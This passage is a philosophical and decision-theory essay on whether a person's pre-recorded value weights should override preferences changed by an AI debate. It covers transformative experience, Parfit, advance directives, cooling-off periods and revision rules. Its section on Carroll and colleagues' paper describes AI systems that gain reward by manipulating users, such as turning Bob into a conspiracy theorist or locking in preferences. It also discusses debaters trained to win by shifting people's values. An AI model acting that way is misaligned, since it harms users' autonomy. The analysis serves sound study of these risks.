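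Paul gives the example of an offer from Dracula to make you a vampire. Your vampire friends assure you that you'll love it, but say you have to become one to understand why. You can't choose by comparing what the two lives would be like for you, because you don't know what being a vampire is like. You also don't know what you would care about afterwards. She makes the same argument about parenthood, where friends can tell you what it was like for them but not what it will be like for you.

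Suppose someone gives family time a weight of 0.2 before their first child is born and 0.5 a year later. Both answers could be sincere, and no interview technique would have produced the second one before the birth. If the first record still applied, it would score jobs by the priorities the person had before they knew what having a child was like.

But a debate can't supply the experience either. A debater who says that parenthood will transform the person's priorities is much like the vampires in Paul's example. Paul doubts their testimony because vampires have a reputation for manipulation and Dracula's kiss may have twisted their desires. Her argument gives the person more reason to distrust an old record than to trust a debater's prediction of how they will feel later.

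Sometimes people deliberately try to acquire a value they don't yet have, which Callard calls aspiration. Suppose Job A involves teaching apprentices. The person finds teaching dull but suspects they haven't learned to appreciate it, and wants to learn. Under the record's definitions, teaching lowers Job A's score for interest, yet it is part of why the person wants the job. Callard calls such reasons proleptic. The person can partly understand them now, but will understand them fully only after acquiring the value.

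Aspiration raises a puzzle, which Callard adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from the values someone already has, they haven't created anything new in themselves. If it doesn't follow, it seems to be something that happened to them rather than something they did. Callard's solution is to let the later self set the standard, so the person's efforts to appreciate teaching succeed or fail by the standards of someone who does appreciate it. A fixed record instead holds the later self to the earlier self's standards.

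Taken alone, this solution would also suit a manipulator, since someone who has been talked into caring more about money may look back and approve of the change. But aspiration takes work. Callard describes people struggling to stay interested and repeatedly trying to get something right without knowing exactly what right would be. Parents and teachers can help, but typically can't bring about such a change unless the person takes part. She also discusses Jean Hampton's view that people shape themselves authentically when they develop traits they want and "not ones that others prefer that you want". Someone who has spent a year trying to enjoy teaching has a good claim to a new weight, and a stronger one than someone who has just heard a twenty-minute speech about money.

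### Moral arguments and past desires

Suppose the debater for Job A argues that people with secure incomes owe more to strangers in danger than they usually give, and that the person could give away the extra £10,000. This argument contains no new fact about how either job scores on the three recorded attributes, so it has no effect under the weighted rule, just like the speech about financial security. But if the person thinks it over and concludes it is correct, they will see their old weight for pay as a mistake.

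In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asks whether people have any reason to act on desires they no longer have. The question is part of his attack on the theory that rational people do whatever is best for themselves over their whole lives. Some desires are conditional on the person still having them. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises, for example, probably wants to do so only if they still feel like it then. Other desires don't have this condition. Parfit imagines spending fifty years trying to save Venice, and wanting it saved whether or not he goes on caring about it. Then a new passion takes over and he stops caring. He asks whether he still has a reason to contribute to the Venice fund.

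For Parfit, whether a person can rationally ignore a past desire depends on how they lost it. If they changed their mind about what is worth wanting, they can ignore the desire, because it rested on a value judgement they now reject. But people can also lose a desire without changing any such judgement. Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later came to prefer something else. He lost the desire without deciding that poetry mattered any less. A theory that counts all the desires of a lifetime equally implies that he still has a strong reason to write poems, which he thinks most people would find hard to believe.

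If Parfit is right, the fact that a person gave family time a weight of 0.5 three weeks ago isn't in itself a reason to give it 0.5 today. He thinks a rational person whose values conflict over time must give priority to the ones they now accept. He applies the same principle to future values, using an example from Thomas Nagel. A young man who loves risk and spontaneity expects to care about security and status in twenty years. If he is convinced that those later values are worthless, he needn't give them equal weight now.

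This helps explain why a binding record can look reasonable when someone makes it and unreasonable when it takes effect. Before the debate, the person may rationally try to prevent a change they would regard as a mistake. After the debate, they accept the new values and, by the same principle, should follow those.

Parfit makes an exception for changes that people regard as corruption, and gives the example of poets who choose worse and worse poems for successive editions of their selected work. Someone who thinks their judgement is declining should give more weight to what they used to value. But Parfit adds that such a person still believes what they used to believe, even if they care less. Similarly, someone who realises that a speech has corrupted their priorities already agrees with the record, although they may need help following it. Enforcing the record overrules only people who think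 their new weights are better, and they are the hardest people to justify overruling.

A defender of the record could reply that it's arrogant to assume today's values are best. Parfit takes this worry seriously and admits he is torn. But he points out that the doubt supports giving weight to the values of everyone who seems as likely to be right, not just to one's own past or future values. So someone who doubts their judgement after a debate would have as much reason to consult a sensible friend as to consult the record.

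### Ulysses and the advance directive

People sometimes arrange in advance for others to ignore what they will say. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The philosopher Jon Elster made this story a standard example of self-binding. Verbeek (2007) explains that, for Elster, someone prefers one option to another if and only if they would choose it when offered both. On this definition, nobody can choose against their current preferences, so Ulysses can't rely on willpower and has to remove options from his later self.

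By this definition, a record displayed on a screen doesn't bind the person, because they can still choose Job A. They have bound themselves if a formula applies the weights and its result is final. If they can reject the result, the record serves as advice.

In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the sailors know which Ulysses to trust. In the story, they have good reason to trust the one who ordered them to ignore his later pleas, because he had been warned about the song and knew what he would ask for when he heard it. He also didn't plan to navigate by the song. If the Sirens had also been singing about rocks ahead, the order would have been unwise. The person in a debate is closer to this second case, because they are there partly to learn something.

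It also matters who does the binding. Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) describes his growing doubt that a constitution is essentially a society binding itself. He was influenced by the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that in politics people try to bind only others. Elster finds this too stark but close to the truth, and points out that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. A company that requires its customers to accept binding records is binding other people, even if it advertises the service as self-control.

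The advance directive in medicine is a closer comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes it as instructions that people leave for medical decisions in case they can no longer make them. Dworkin (1986) gives one of the best-known arguments for following such instructions even when the patient now wants something else, in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*.

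Dworkin asks why anyone should respect decisions that seem bad for the person making them. The evidentiary view is that people usually know their own interests best. That view gives little support to an old directive, because people are poor judges of what they would want in circumstances they have never experienced. Dworkin prefers the integrity view, which is that autonomy lets people shape their whole lives according to their own values. On that view, a competent person may decide how others should treat them if they develop dementia, and the decision still holds even if they later ask for something different. He calls this precedent autonomy.

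Dworkin tests the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. In one version, an accident leaves the man temporarily deranged and he demands a transfusion. Dworkin thinks that giving it would violate his autonomy, because he never changed his mind while he was competent. In another, the man is competent, finds that he wants to live, and pleads for the transfusion. Everyone is confident that he will be appalled by this tomorrow. Dworkin thinks the doctors should give it to him anyway, because the plea is a fresh exercise of autonomy.

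So even Dworkin, who strongly defends earlier decisions, lets a competent person overturn them, including out of weakness and in ways they will regret. By competence he means a general capacity to direct one's life by a coherent set of values. Someone judging a debate about their job has that capacity, and one clever speech doesn't destroy it. He also says competent people are free to make poor investments provided others don't deceive them or withhold information, which suggests a reason to disregard a change that a debater produced by lying. It is less clear what his view implies about a debater who shifts the weights using only true statements.

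Dworkin also requires that the patient actually made an earlier decision that anticipated their present circumstances. It isn't enough that refusing treatment would fit how they used to live. So a record that never mentions independence or a mother's care can't count as an earlier decision about either.

Dworkin later discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed extremely happy, reading her mystery novel in no particular order and painting the same picture every day. His view implies that if she had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment, doctors should follow it. In *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) argues that doctors should sometimes disregard directives that would hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. She also questions how well informed such directives are, since people can't know beforehand how dementia will change what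 they value.

Others dispute how much Margo has lost, or what follows from it. Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, challenges the view that patients with dementia no longer have the capacity for autonomy. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* argues that following a directive doesn't serve a patient's autonomy once they have lost the values behind it. These disagreements are about patients whose ability to decide is impaired or in doubt. The person comparing two jobs can decide, so the arguments on either side do little to support a binding record.

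### When the reward function itself can change

Anyone who builds an AI system to serve a person over time has to decide whether it should follow the person's earlier preferences or their later ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to forget that and order fast food. Designers usually train AI systems to maximise one fixed reward function, a rule that scores what happens, which cannot represent Alice changing her mind.

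Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions, which has states of the world, actions the AI can take, a rule for how actions change the world, and a reward function. They add a set of cognitive states for the person, written θ, each with its own reward function. A cognitive state includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as beliefs, emotions and preferences. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the world.

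Let r(θ, t) be the reward that a person in cognitive state θ would give to what happens at step t. The person starts in state θ₀ and is in state θₙ after n steps. Three possible objectives for the AI are:

| Objective | Total that the AI maximises | Who evaluates each step |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | r(θ₀, 0) + r(θ₀, 1) + … + r(θ₀, n−1) | The person as they were at the start |
| Real-time reward | r(θ₀, 0) + r(θ₁, 1) + … + r(θₙ₋₁, n−1) | The person as they are at that step |
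| Final reward | r(θₙ, 0) + r(θₙ, 1) + … + r(θₙ, n−1) | The person as they are at the end |

A debate in which the person picks a winner resembles the final-reward objective, because the debaters have already influenced the person by the time of the verdict. A binding record is closer to the initial-reward objective, but only partly, since it fixes the person's weights while letting their beliefs about the jobs change.

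In one of the paper's examples, an AI system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob never wants to see them, but once the system has influenced him, he always does. If the system stops showing them to him, he returns to his natural state.

With real-time reward, the first dose scores −100 because Bob still dislikes it. The second scores +100, which cancels the loss, and the third puts the system ahead. If the system plans for more than two steps, its best policy is therefore to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way. Final reward is worse, because manipulating Bob is the best policy even for a system that plans only one step ahead.

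Initial reward protects Bob if he starts in his natural state, because the system then does best by leaving him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the result is lock-in: the system will keep feeding him conspiracy theories and, if he recovers, will draw him back in against his current wishes. Asking Bob for his preferences again may not help, because a Bob whom the system has kept as a conspiracy theorist will ask for more of the same.

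Maximising a person's initial reward can also push them away from the preferences it is supposed to serve. Carroll and colleagues show this with Derek, a character adapted from Parfit's would-be poet. Derek's greatest ambition is to write poetry, but he isn't pursuing it. An AI assistant could motivate him to start, but once he lives as a poet, he will dislike it. If the assistant maximises his initial reward, it will encourage him to become a poet and remain one indefinitely, even though he no longer has that ambition and his new reward function assigns −10 to each further step.

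Carroll and colleagues compare these three objectives with five others:

| Objective | Idea | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Use the preferences the person would have developed without the AI | Can't help the person improve on that course, and still fails Derek |
| Constrained real-time | Use current preferences, but forbid the AI to alter how they develop | In most of the examples, only doing nothing is acceptable |
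| Myopic | Consider only the next step | Still rewards clickbait, which pleases people briefly and then loses their trust |
| Privileged | Use one set of preferences that someone has judged correct | Someone has to make that judgement, and Derek's problem remains |
| ParetoUD | Act only if every reachable version of the person finds the result at least as good as inaction | For Bob, only doing nothing qualifies |

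All eight either permit influence that the person may have good reason to reject or are too cautious to be useful in many situations. The examples are very simple and were built to expose failures, so they don't show how often real systems would fail. But these failures occur even though the examples assume that the designer knows the person's reward functions and exactly how they change. Real designers know much less, and learning more wouldn't remove the problem.

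The model also shows why people can't tell considered changes from manipulated ones by the numbers alone. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence on Bob seem desirable. If the system played him music that he hated at first and came to love, the rewards could be identical, but most people would object less. Similarly, a shift of 0.1 in weight from family time to pay might result from a mother's need for care or from a manipulative speech. To judge which it was, someone has to know what caused the change and what the person thinks of it. The model can't directly represent a person's preferences about how their own preferences change, although the reasons in a record and its list of what would change each weight come close to doing so.

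### One verdict or a long-running assistant

The model's definition of influence is the part that best fits a debate. Carroll and colleagues say an AI influences a person's reward function if the function develops differently than it would have without the AI. If the person's weights move further after a debate than they did between two earlier interviews, something in the debate probably influenced them. This definition covers good influence as well as bad, so detecting influence doesn't settle whether the new weights should be kept.

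The model describes the debaters' incentives less well, because they are trying to win one verdict rather than maximise the person's total reward over many steps. If the formula applies fixed weights, the debaters gain nothing by preserving those weights in the person's mind, and they have no chance to do so after the debate ends. The person may get the wrong recommendation, but they can still change their priorities the next day.

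A long-running assistant can cause far more lock-in. Suppose it uses the recorded weights to filter job adverts, arrange the person's calendar and choose what they read. If the record has a low weight for pay, the assistant may never show them the well-paid jobs that would have made them reconsider. It might also decline invitations that would have introduced them to new interests. When it asks for new weights, the person may repeat the old ones because they have seen so little that would change their mind.

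Influencing a person can also earn a system more reward when it works over a long period. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases, that a system that maximises real-time reward will permanently change a person if the change raises average real-time reward and the system plans far enough ahead. For example, if the change loses 20 points at first and then gains 1 point a week, the system recovers the loss after 20 weeks. Shorter planning rules out influence that needs many steps, but it isn't always safer, as the clickbait example shows.

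A single verdict can still reproduce Derek's problem. The person may take a job because it fits their recorded weights, and the job may then change them into someone who dislikes it, even if no AI system keeps pushing them. How much this matters depends on how easily they can reverse the decision. If they take Job B and want something else after a year, they can usually apply for another job. But if the debate was about having a child, one verdict based on outdated weights could commit them for life.

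## Rules for revising the record

A rule for revising the record has to take into account why the person's weights changed, because different causes can lead to the same new weights. Someone might ask for 0.4 for family time, 0.3 for interest and 0.3 for pay because their mother needs care, or because they heard a moving speech about financial security.

Ammann takes this approach in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of forum posts arguing that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. For Ammann, legitimacy depends on the process that produced the new values, whether or not those values are good. The posts give the example of two people who come to love jazz. One suspects that jazz has something worth appreciating and keeps going to concerts until they can hear it. The other joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses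 drugs and psychological techniques on its members. The main difference is how far each person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

Ammann finds it harder to assess the case of someone whose video app keeps recommending jazz until they become obsessed with it. They never set out to like jazz, but they could have stopped watching. A debate judge is in a similar position because they agreed to listen, but the debaters chose what they heard.

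### Four questions to ask about a change

One question is whether the person would have accepted the process beforehand. This follows from Ammann's emphasis on self-direction, and the record already contains part of the answer in its list of what would change each weight. But people can accept every step of a process whose outcome they would have hated. A cult member may have chosen the first few meetings freely, and anyone who agrees to a debate has agreed to hear the speech about financial security. Relying on this question also gives too much authority to a narrow-minded earlier self. Someone whose parents taught them that discussing money is vulgar might have refused any conversation about it, including one that would have done them good.

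Another question is whether the person still endorses the change once they know how it came about. This question is central to the philosopher John Christman's account of autonomy, which Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993). According to Christman, people are autonomous with respect to a desire if they paid attention to how it developed and didn't resist, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention. Their self-reflection must also be uninhibited, minimally rational, and free of self-deception. Christman later told Mele that he wanted to require people to be minimally rational in the present as well as while the desire developed.

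In the job example, someone could tell the person that the speech contained no facts about either job, and that a speech about money suits Job A because pay is its strongest attribute. If the person still thinks pay deserves 0.3, the change passes. But a devoted cult member may know exactly how the cult converted them and feel grateful. Christman's conditions exclude this member if the cult damaged their ability to reflect, though someone has to establish that it did. The question can also lead people to reject good changes. If a debater brought up the mother's care at the moment most likely to upset the person, they may resent the tactic so much that they dismiss a sound point.

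A third question is whether the change lasts and survives hearing the arguments in a different order. The shifts in priorities after talking to chatbots had largely faded by the next task, so time alone will remove some influences. Order can also matter, as Weber, Johnson and colleagues (2007) found in *Asymmetric Discounting in Intertemporal Choice*, which studied why people are less patient when considering delaying something than when considering bringing it forward. The difference appeared when participants listed their reasons in the order people naturally use for each kind of decision, and disappeared when they reversed that order. To check for this effect, the person judging the jobs could write down the case for Job B before the case for Job A, or reread the debate with the speeches swapped.

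A change can last even if it wasn't carefully considered. The cult member may love jazz for forty years, and Teng and colleagues' chatbot changed moral verdicts that were still different two weeks later. Good changes can also fade. Someone may come home from visiting their mother determined to help, slip back into old habits within a month, and later regret slipping back.

The last question is whether the person can give reasons for the change. It reflects a common view that manipulation works by getting around a person's reasoning. If someone says that their mother will need paid care, others can check this and ask what it will cost. But people are good at producing reasons, as the participants showed when they defended moral opinions they had never given, and a debater can supply plenty. Some people with good grounds for a change also find it hard to explain. A new parent who now gives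 family time 0.5 may be able to say only that it feels different, and someone learning to enjoy teaching doesn't yet fully understand why it is worth enjoying.

### Why philosophers can't settle the hard cases

Each of these questions identifies something important about manipulation, but philosophers don't agree on what manipulation is. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) groups most accounts by whether they treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. It describes two main versions of the first and raises problems for all these accounts. The last column shows how each account applies to the speech about financial security.

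| Manipulation is | Problem for the account | Is the speech manipulative? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Nagging and guilt trips are obvious to their targets | Probably not, since the person knows which side the debater is on |
| Non-rational influence | Graphic warnings about smoking seem acceptable even if they tell people nothing new | Yes, if it works mainly by frightening the person |
| Trickery that produces faulty beliefs, emotions or patterns of attention | Nagging and peer pressure need no trick | Yes, if the person now pays too much attention to money |
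| Pressure that falls short of coercion | Deception can work without any pressure | Yes, if it makes the person feel guilty about choosing Job B |

The trickery account seems to describe the speech best. One version, by the philosopher Robert Noggle, counts attention as faulty when someone attends too much to something less relevant to the choice. But the person's weight for pay is supposed to express how much money matters to this choice. Someone can call the attention excessive only if they have already decided that 0.3 is too high.

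Accounts of manipulation that depend on the manipulator's state of mind are also hard to apply to an AI debater. The philosopher Claudia Mills describes a manipulator as someone who knowingly presents bad reasons as good ones. A system trained to win produces whatever arguments tend to win, and it may be impossible to tell whether it knew a particular argument was bad. Other philosophers count an influence as manipulative if it introduces bad reasons, whatever the manipulator thinks of them. Somebody then has to decide which reasons are bad, and in a dispute about values the person and the debater may disagree about that too.

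Despite these disagreements, choosing a speech because it will shift someone's weights is worse than asking a question whose wording happens to shift them. Someone might argue that a debater is entitled to affect the recorded weights because an interviewer inevitably does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges, which are subtle ways of steering people's choices, with the example of a man on a crowded train who deliberately bumps a rival job candidate out of the door just before it closes. Passengers can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't excuse him.

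### Waiting before a change takes effect

Without an agreed definition, the practical approach is to put changes through a process that makes passing influences less likely to affect the record. The simplest rule is that nobody can change the record on the day of a debate. *Waiting to Choose* (Imas, Kuhn and Mironova, 2022) reports several experiments, including one in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in which people had to wait between learning about their options and choosing. Waiting made their decisions substantially less short-sighted. The experiments measured patience rather than value weights, so they support pausing in general more than this particular use of it.

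Consumer law provides a less encouraging precedent. US rules give buyers a three-day cooling-off period to cancel certain contracts. The law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed businesses subject to these rules for *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014). According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Consumers rarely use the right to cancel a contract* (2014), more than two-thirds of the 155 businesses in his analysis said customers never or almost never cancelled. Only five reported losing more than 10% of their customers to cancellation.

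In an interview for Marketplace's *Cooling-off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern says the cooling-off rule may work even if no one uses it, because sellers who know that buyers can cancel may offer better deals. Alternatively, he says, the rule may do no good at all. He adds that it costs businesses little.

Harrison, in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work*, favours the second explanation. In an online survey, he and a colleague tested how 759 Australian consumers responded to cooling-off periods. People didn't change their minds even when they considered the alternative better. Harrison thinks this is because people value things more once they own them and find it hard to admit a mistake. He proposes reversing the default, so that a contract signed at home would lapse unless the buyer confirmed it between 24 and 48 hours later. The seller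 couldn't contact the buyer in the meantime.

New weights should lapse unless the person confirms them after the wait. If they took effect immediately and the person had a week to cancel, most people would probably do nothing, whatever they thought of the change. But requiring confirmation will also block some considered changes, because people forget or put things off. About 30% of the consumers in Harrison's research responded only when the seller contacted them to ask if they still wanted to opt in. Someone with no stake in the result should therefore remind the person, preferably by speaking to them. In Sovern's survey, businesses that told customers about their right to cancel both aloud and in writing were more than twice as likely to see cancellations as those that did so only in writing.

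The length of the wait should depend partly on how much the person has already thought about the decision. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* notes that buyers rarely use cooling-off periods where a long time passes between starting a purchase and signing the contract. Someone who had been worrying about their mother's care for months before the debate probably gains little from waiting another week. For a new idea, a week seems reasonable, since most of the relative shift in weights in Simon and colleagues' job experiment had disappeared by then. If a job offer expires sooner, the person can ask for an extension, but the employer may refuse.

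### Asking again without the debaters

After the wait, the person answers the original swing questions again, with the same wording and ranges, before looking at their old weights. The debaters take no part, for the same reason that Harrison wants to keep sellers away. The person can reread the debate, since a fact in it may have changed their mind, but neither side can add to it.

The new answers are evidence of a change only if they fall clearly outside the range of the person's answers before the debate. By this stage, the person probably has a favourite job, and their weights may shift to fit it. The interviewer can reduce this problem by also asking for trade-offs between imaginary jobs that don't resemble either offer, and checking whether the answers imply the same weights.

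For each weight that has changed, the person then writes down why, in their own words and before rereading the debate. For example, "My mother will need paid care within a few years" explains why pay now has more weight and why the person didn't think of it earlier. The reason doesn't have to be a new fact, because that requirement would block revisions by anyone who had concluded, after careful thought, that they ought to give more to strangers in danger.

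The person's written reason for a revision shouldn't have to be eloquent. If it did, articulate people would find it easier to revise their records than people with equally good reasons who struggle to express them. The written reason is useful mainly because the person can reread it later and check whether it still convinces them. Someone else can also use it as a basis for questions.

### Help from someone who knows the person

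Psychiatry has the most experience with instructions that are meant to hold even if the person later objects. A self-binding directive lets someone with a condition such as bipolar disorder ask clinicians in advance to treat them during a crisis, even if they refuse treatment at the time.

In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) surveyed 932 people in the UK who reported having bipolar disorder, and 77% thought self-binding directives were a good idea. Among the 565 who gave reasons clear enough to analyse, 82% supported the directives, 7% were ambivalent and 12% were opposed. Of the supporters, 89% said their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill, while 40% of the opponents said their thinking during illness is still valid.

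These figures may overstate support. Only 5.61% of the charity's mailing list completed the survey or a parallel one for carers, and the question began by saying that some people think self-binding is a good idea. The main reason for supporting directives also applies poorly to debates. Many respondents had been through severe episodes and could compare their thinking when ill and when well. Someone judging a debate about their job rarely has comparable evidence that debates distort their thinking.

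The Netherlands has had legally enforceable self-binding directives since 2008. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025) describes the requirements. When a person writes a directive, someone must assess whether they are capable of making the decision. The directive must name a contact person and state when treatment should begin, what it should involve, how long it can last and when the directive expires. Before compulsory treatment can begin under the directive, a second psychiatrist must review the case and a judge must authorise the treatment.

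Few people have used the system. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with seven people who had a directive, 13 professionals and a policy expert. One nurse practitioner described a patient who should have had authorisation within three days but didn't get it, even though everyone, including the court, agreed that it was urgent. Interviewees also worried that people might not keep their directives up to date. If changing a record of value weights is this slow, people may give up on keeping one, or the offer may expire before they can change their old weights, leaving those weights to decide the matter.

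The interviews also show why it helps to involve someone who knows the person well. One woman's sister phoned to say that things were going badly. The staff had seen her the day before and thought nothing was wrong, but the sister recognized the problem because she had seen it happen before, and within a few weeks it was clear that she was right. A sister or an old friend might likewise notice that someone who has never cared about money is suddenly repeating a debater's phrases about it.

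The person's partner would know them best but isn't neutral, since both pay and family time affect the partner directly. Van Melle and colleagues quote a psychologist who suggests that relatives and professionals can check each other's influence on a directive. For the job decision, a friend could read the written reasons while fixed software collected the weights, so that neither controlled the whole revision. King's College London's *A systematic review of the reasons behind self-binding directives* also recommends support for people writing directives and independent review, and calls for pilot projects to test these safeguards.

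The friend should be able to ask questions and request one more week, but not forbid the change. The person can make their own decisions, and a veto would impose the friend's view of how much money matters.

### Limiting the size of a change

A cap would stop any revision from moving more than a set amount of weight. In a close decision, the choice of cap can determine the result, so whoever sets it after seeing the two offers is in effect choosing the job. For example, moving the maximum from family time to pay leaves Job B ahead by 1 point if the cap is 0.05, but puts Job A ahead by 1 point if the cap is 0.07.

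A cap also restricts large changes, even though people often have good reasons for them. Someone whose partner dies may need to rethink all their weights at once. A debater who can arrange several sessions can get around the cap by staying under it each time, since two shifts of 0.05 are enough to put Job A ahead by 4 points.

Rules for revising the record could include a waiting period, a cap or both, and one experiment suggests that people who set rules for others don't treat the first as a substitute for the second. Grossmann (2025), in *Paternalism and Deliberation*, used a game with 25 boxes worth $20 each, one of which, if opened, wiped out everything the player had won. Members of the US public decided how many boxes a player could open. They didn't set looser caps for players who had a day to think or could revise their choice. Those who chose to impose the day's wait themselves didn't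 loosen the cap either.

The rule-makers did expect players to take less risk after a day's thought, but expected only a small improvement. Grossmann suggests that waiting affects moderate players while caps restrain extreme ones, which would be a sensible reason to use both. The experiment measured which rules people chose, not whether those rules helped anyone. It is still a warning that designers may keep adding safeguards without relaxing existing ones, until almost nobody can change their record.

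It would be better to use the size of a change only to decide how closely to examine it. Even then, size is a crude guide, because a shift of 0.06 can tie these two jobs while a shift of 0.3 may make no difference to another pair. Whether the new weights change the choice matters more.

### Two verdicts

The two-verdict rule checks this directly. After the debate, the person gives new weights before seeing any totals. The formula then calculates one result with the recorded weights and another with the new ones. If the person gives family time 0.4, interest 0.3 and pay 0.3, and none of the attribute scores have changed, the totals are:

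- Job A: 0.4 × 30 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.3 × 90 = 60
- Job B: 0.4 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.3 × 40 = 56

With the recorded weights, Job A trailed 54 to 60. It now leads by 4 points. The person's beliefs about the jobs have not changed, and they can see that moving 0.1 of weight from family time to pay accounts for the whole reversal.

Most debates will also change some scores. The next table adds the four arguments about on-call weekends, money worries and the bonus. These arguments lowered both Job A's pay score and Job B's family-time score to 70.

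| | Recorded weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Scores before the debate | A 54, B 60 | A 60, B 56 |
| Scores after the debate | A 50, B 55 | A 54, B 52 |

The person should compare the two results in the bottom row, because both use everything they have learned about the jobs. Job B scores 5 points higher with the recorded weights, and Job A scores 2 points higher with the new ones, so the choice still depends on which weights the person uses. If the same job had scored higher with both, the person could have taken it without working out whether the debate had manipulated them.

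This is like the ParetoUD objective that Carroll and colleagues propose, but it checks only two versions of the person instead of every reachable one. Agreement is therefore much more likely, but it gives less protection. If advertising had already distorted the person's weights before they were recorded, and the debate distorted them further in the same direction, both results could favour the wrong job.

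When the results differ, the rule doesn't determine which to follow. The recorded weights can stand during a waiting period, after which the person answers the questions again. If their new answers shift only 0.02 from family time to pay compared with the record, Job B leads by 4 points on the original scores, and the effect of the speech seems to have worn off. If they give 0.41, 0.29 and 0.30 and explain about their mother, Job A leads by 3.2 points, and they have good grounds for updating the record.

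One drawback is that the person now knows roughly which weights produce which job. Someone who is set on Job A can give those weights again. The rule can't prevent this, but it makes it harder to believe that the choice came from the facts about the jobs.

### When refusing every change is better

All these steps take time, so it is worth asking when a simpler policy would do as well. The comparison of harms that applied to fixing the weights applies here too. If q is the share of requested changes that are manipulated, M the loss from following one of these and R the loss from refusing a considered change, refusing every change is better than accepting every change when

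qM > (1 − q)R

which is the same as q > R / (M + R). If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 0.5, so refusing every change is better once more than half of them are manipulated. If refusing a considered change does three times as much harm, the threshold rises to 0.75.

The two verdicts give a rough idea of M and R. With the original scores, wrongly following the new weights leads to a job that is 6 points worse by the recorded weights, and wrongly keeping the recorded weights leads to one that is 4 points worse by the new weights. These figures put the threshold at 4 / 10 = 0.4. But an extra £1,000 a year adds 1 point under the recorded weights and 1.5 under the new ones, so the 6-point loss is worth £6,000 a year and the 4-point loss about £2,700. Measured in pounds, the threshold is about 0.31.

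Neither figure is clearly right, because £1,000 matters more to the person with the new weights. Carroll and colleagues point out that combining one person's preferences at different times is in some ways like combining the preferences of different people. The totals also leave out consequences that the attributes don't cover, such as the mother going without care.

Whatever the threshold is, nobody knows whether q is above it. Researchers would need an agreed definition of a manipulated change to count such changes, and philosophers disagree about how to define one.

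Neither the persuasion experiments nor benchmarks for AI systems supply the number. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI assistants avoid manipulating users' values. In each test, a simulated user has an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, and must choose between it and an ordinary benefit such as money. Another AI system grades whether the assistant respects the unusual value or steers the user towards the benefit. Anthropic's models did best overall across the benchmark's six kinds of behaviour but worst on this one. The scores can help people compare assistants, but the tests involve no real users, so the scores can't measure how often people change their minds or how many of those changes are manipulated.

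Even a good estimate of q might not apply elsewhere, because the share depends on the debaters, the rules and the person. Introducing a rule could also change q. For example, if the system accepted any change that came with a written reason, training would favour debaters who gave people reasons to write down, and q would rise among the accepted changes.

The exact value of q would matter less if the revision process could tell manipulated changes from considered ones reasonably well. Suppose it accepts 30% of manipulated changes and blocks 20% of considered ones. The average loss is then 0.3qM + 0.2(1 − q)R. If M and R are equal, this is smaller than the loss from either accepting or refusing every change when q is between about 0.22 and 0.73. If R is three times M, the range is about 0.46 to 0.89. The error rates are invented, and the calculation ignores the burden of the process itself,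 but in this example even an unreliable check can do better than either blanket policy.

The law on advance directives suggests how strict to make such a process when q is unknown. Gloeckler and colleagues explain that Germany has no formal requirements for revoking or amending an advance directive. They think this makes sense because the main danger lies in refusing treatment in advance, and someone who revokes a refusal can still get care. In the Netherlands, people can change a self-binding directive only under the same conditions that applied when they made it. An easier process would let them cancel the directive during the crisis it was written for.

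The same reasoning applies to recorded weights. If the new weights favour a move that the person can't undo, while the old ones would let them decide later, M is probably larger than R, so the process should be strict. If keeping the old weights means losing the only chance to do something, R may be larger, so a short wait and a written reason should be enough.
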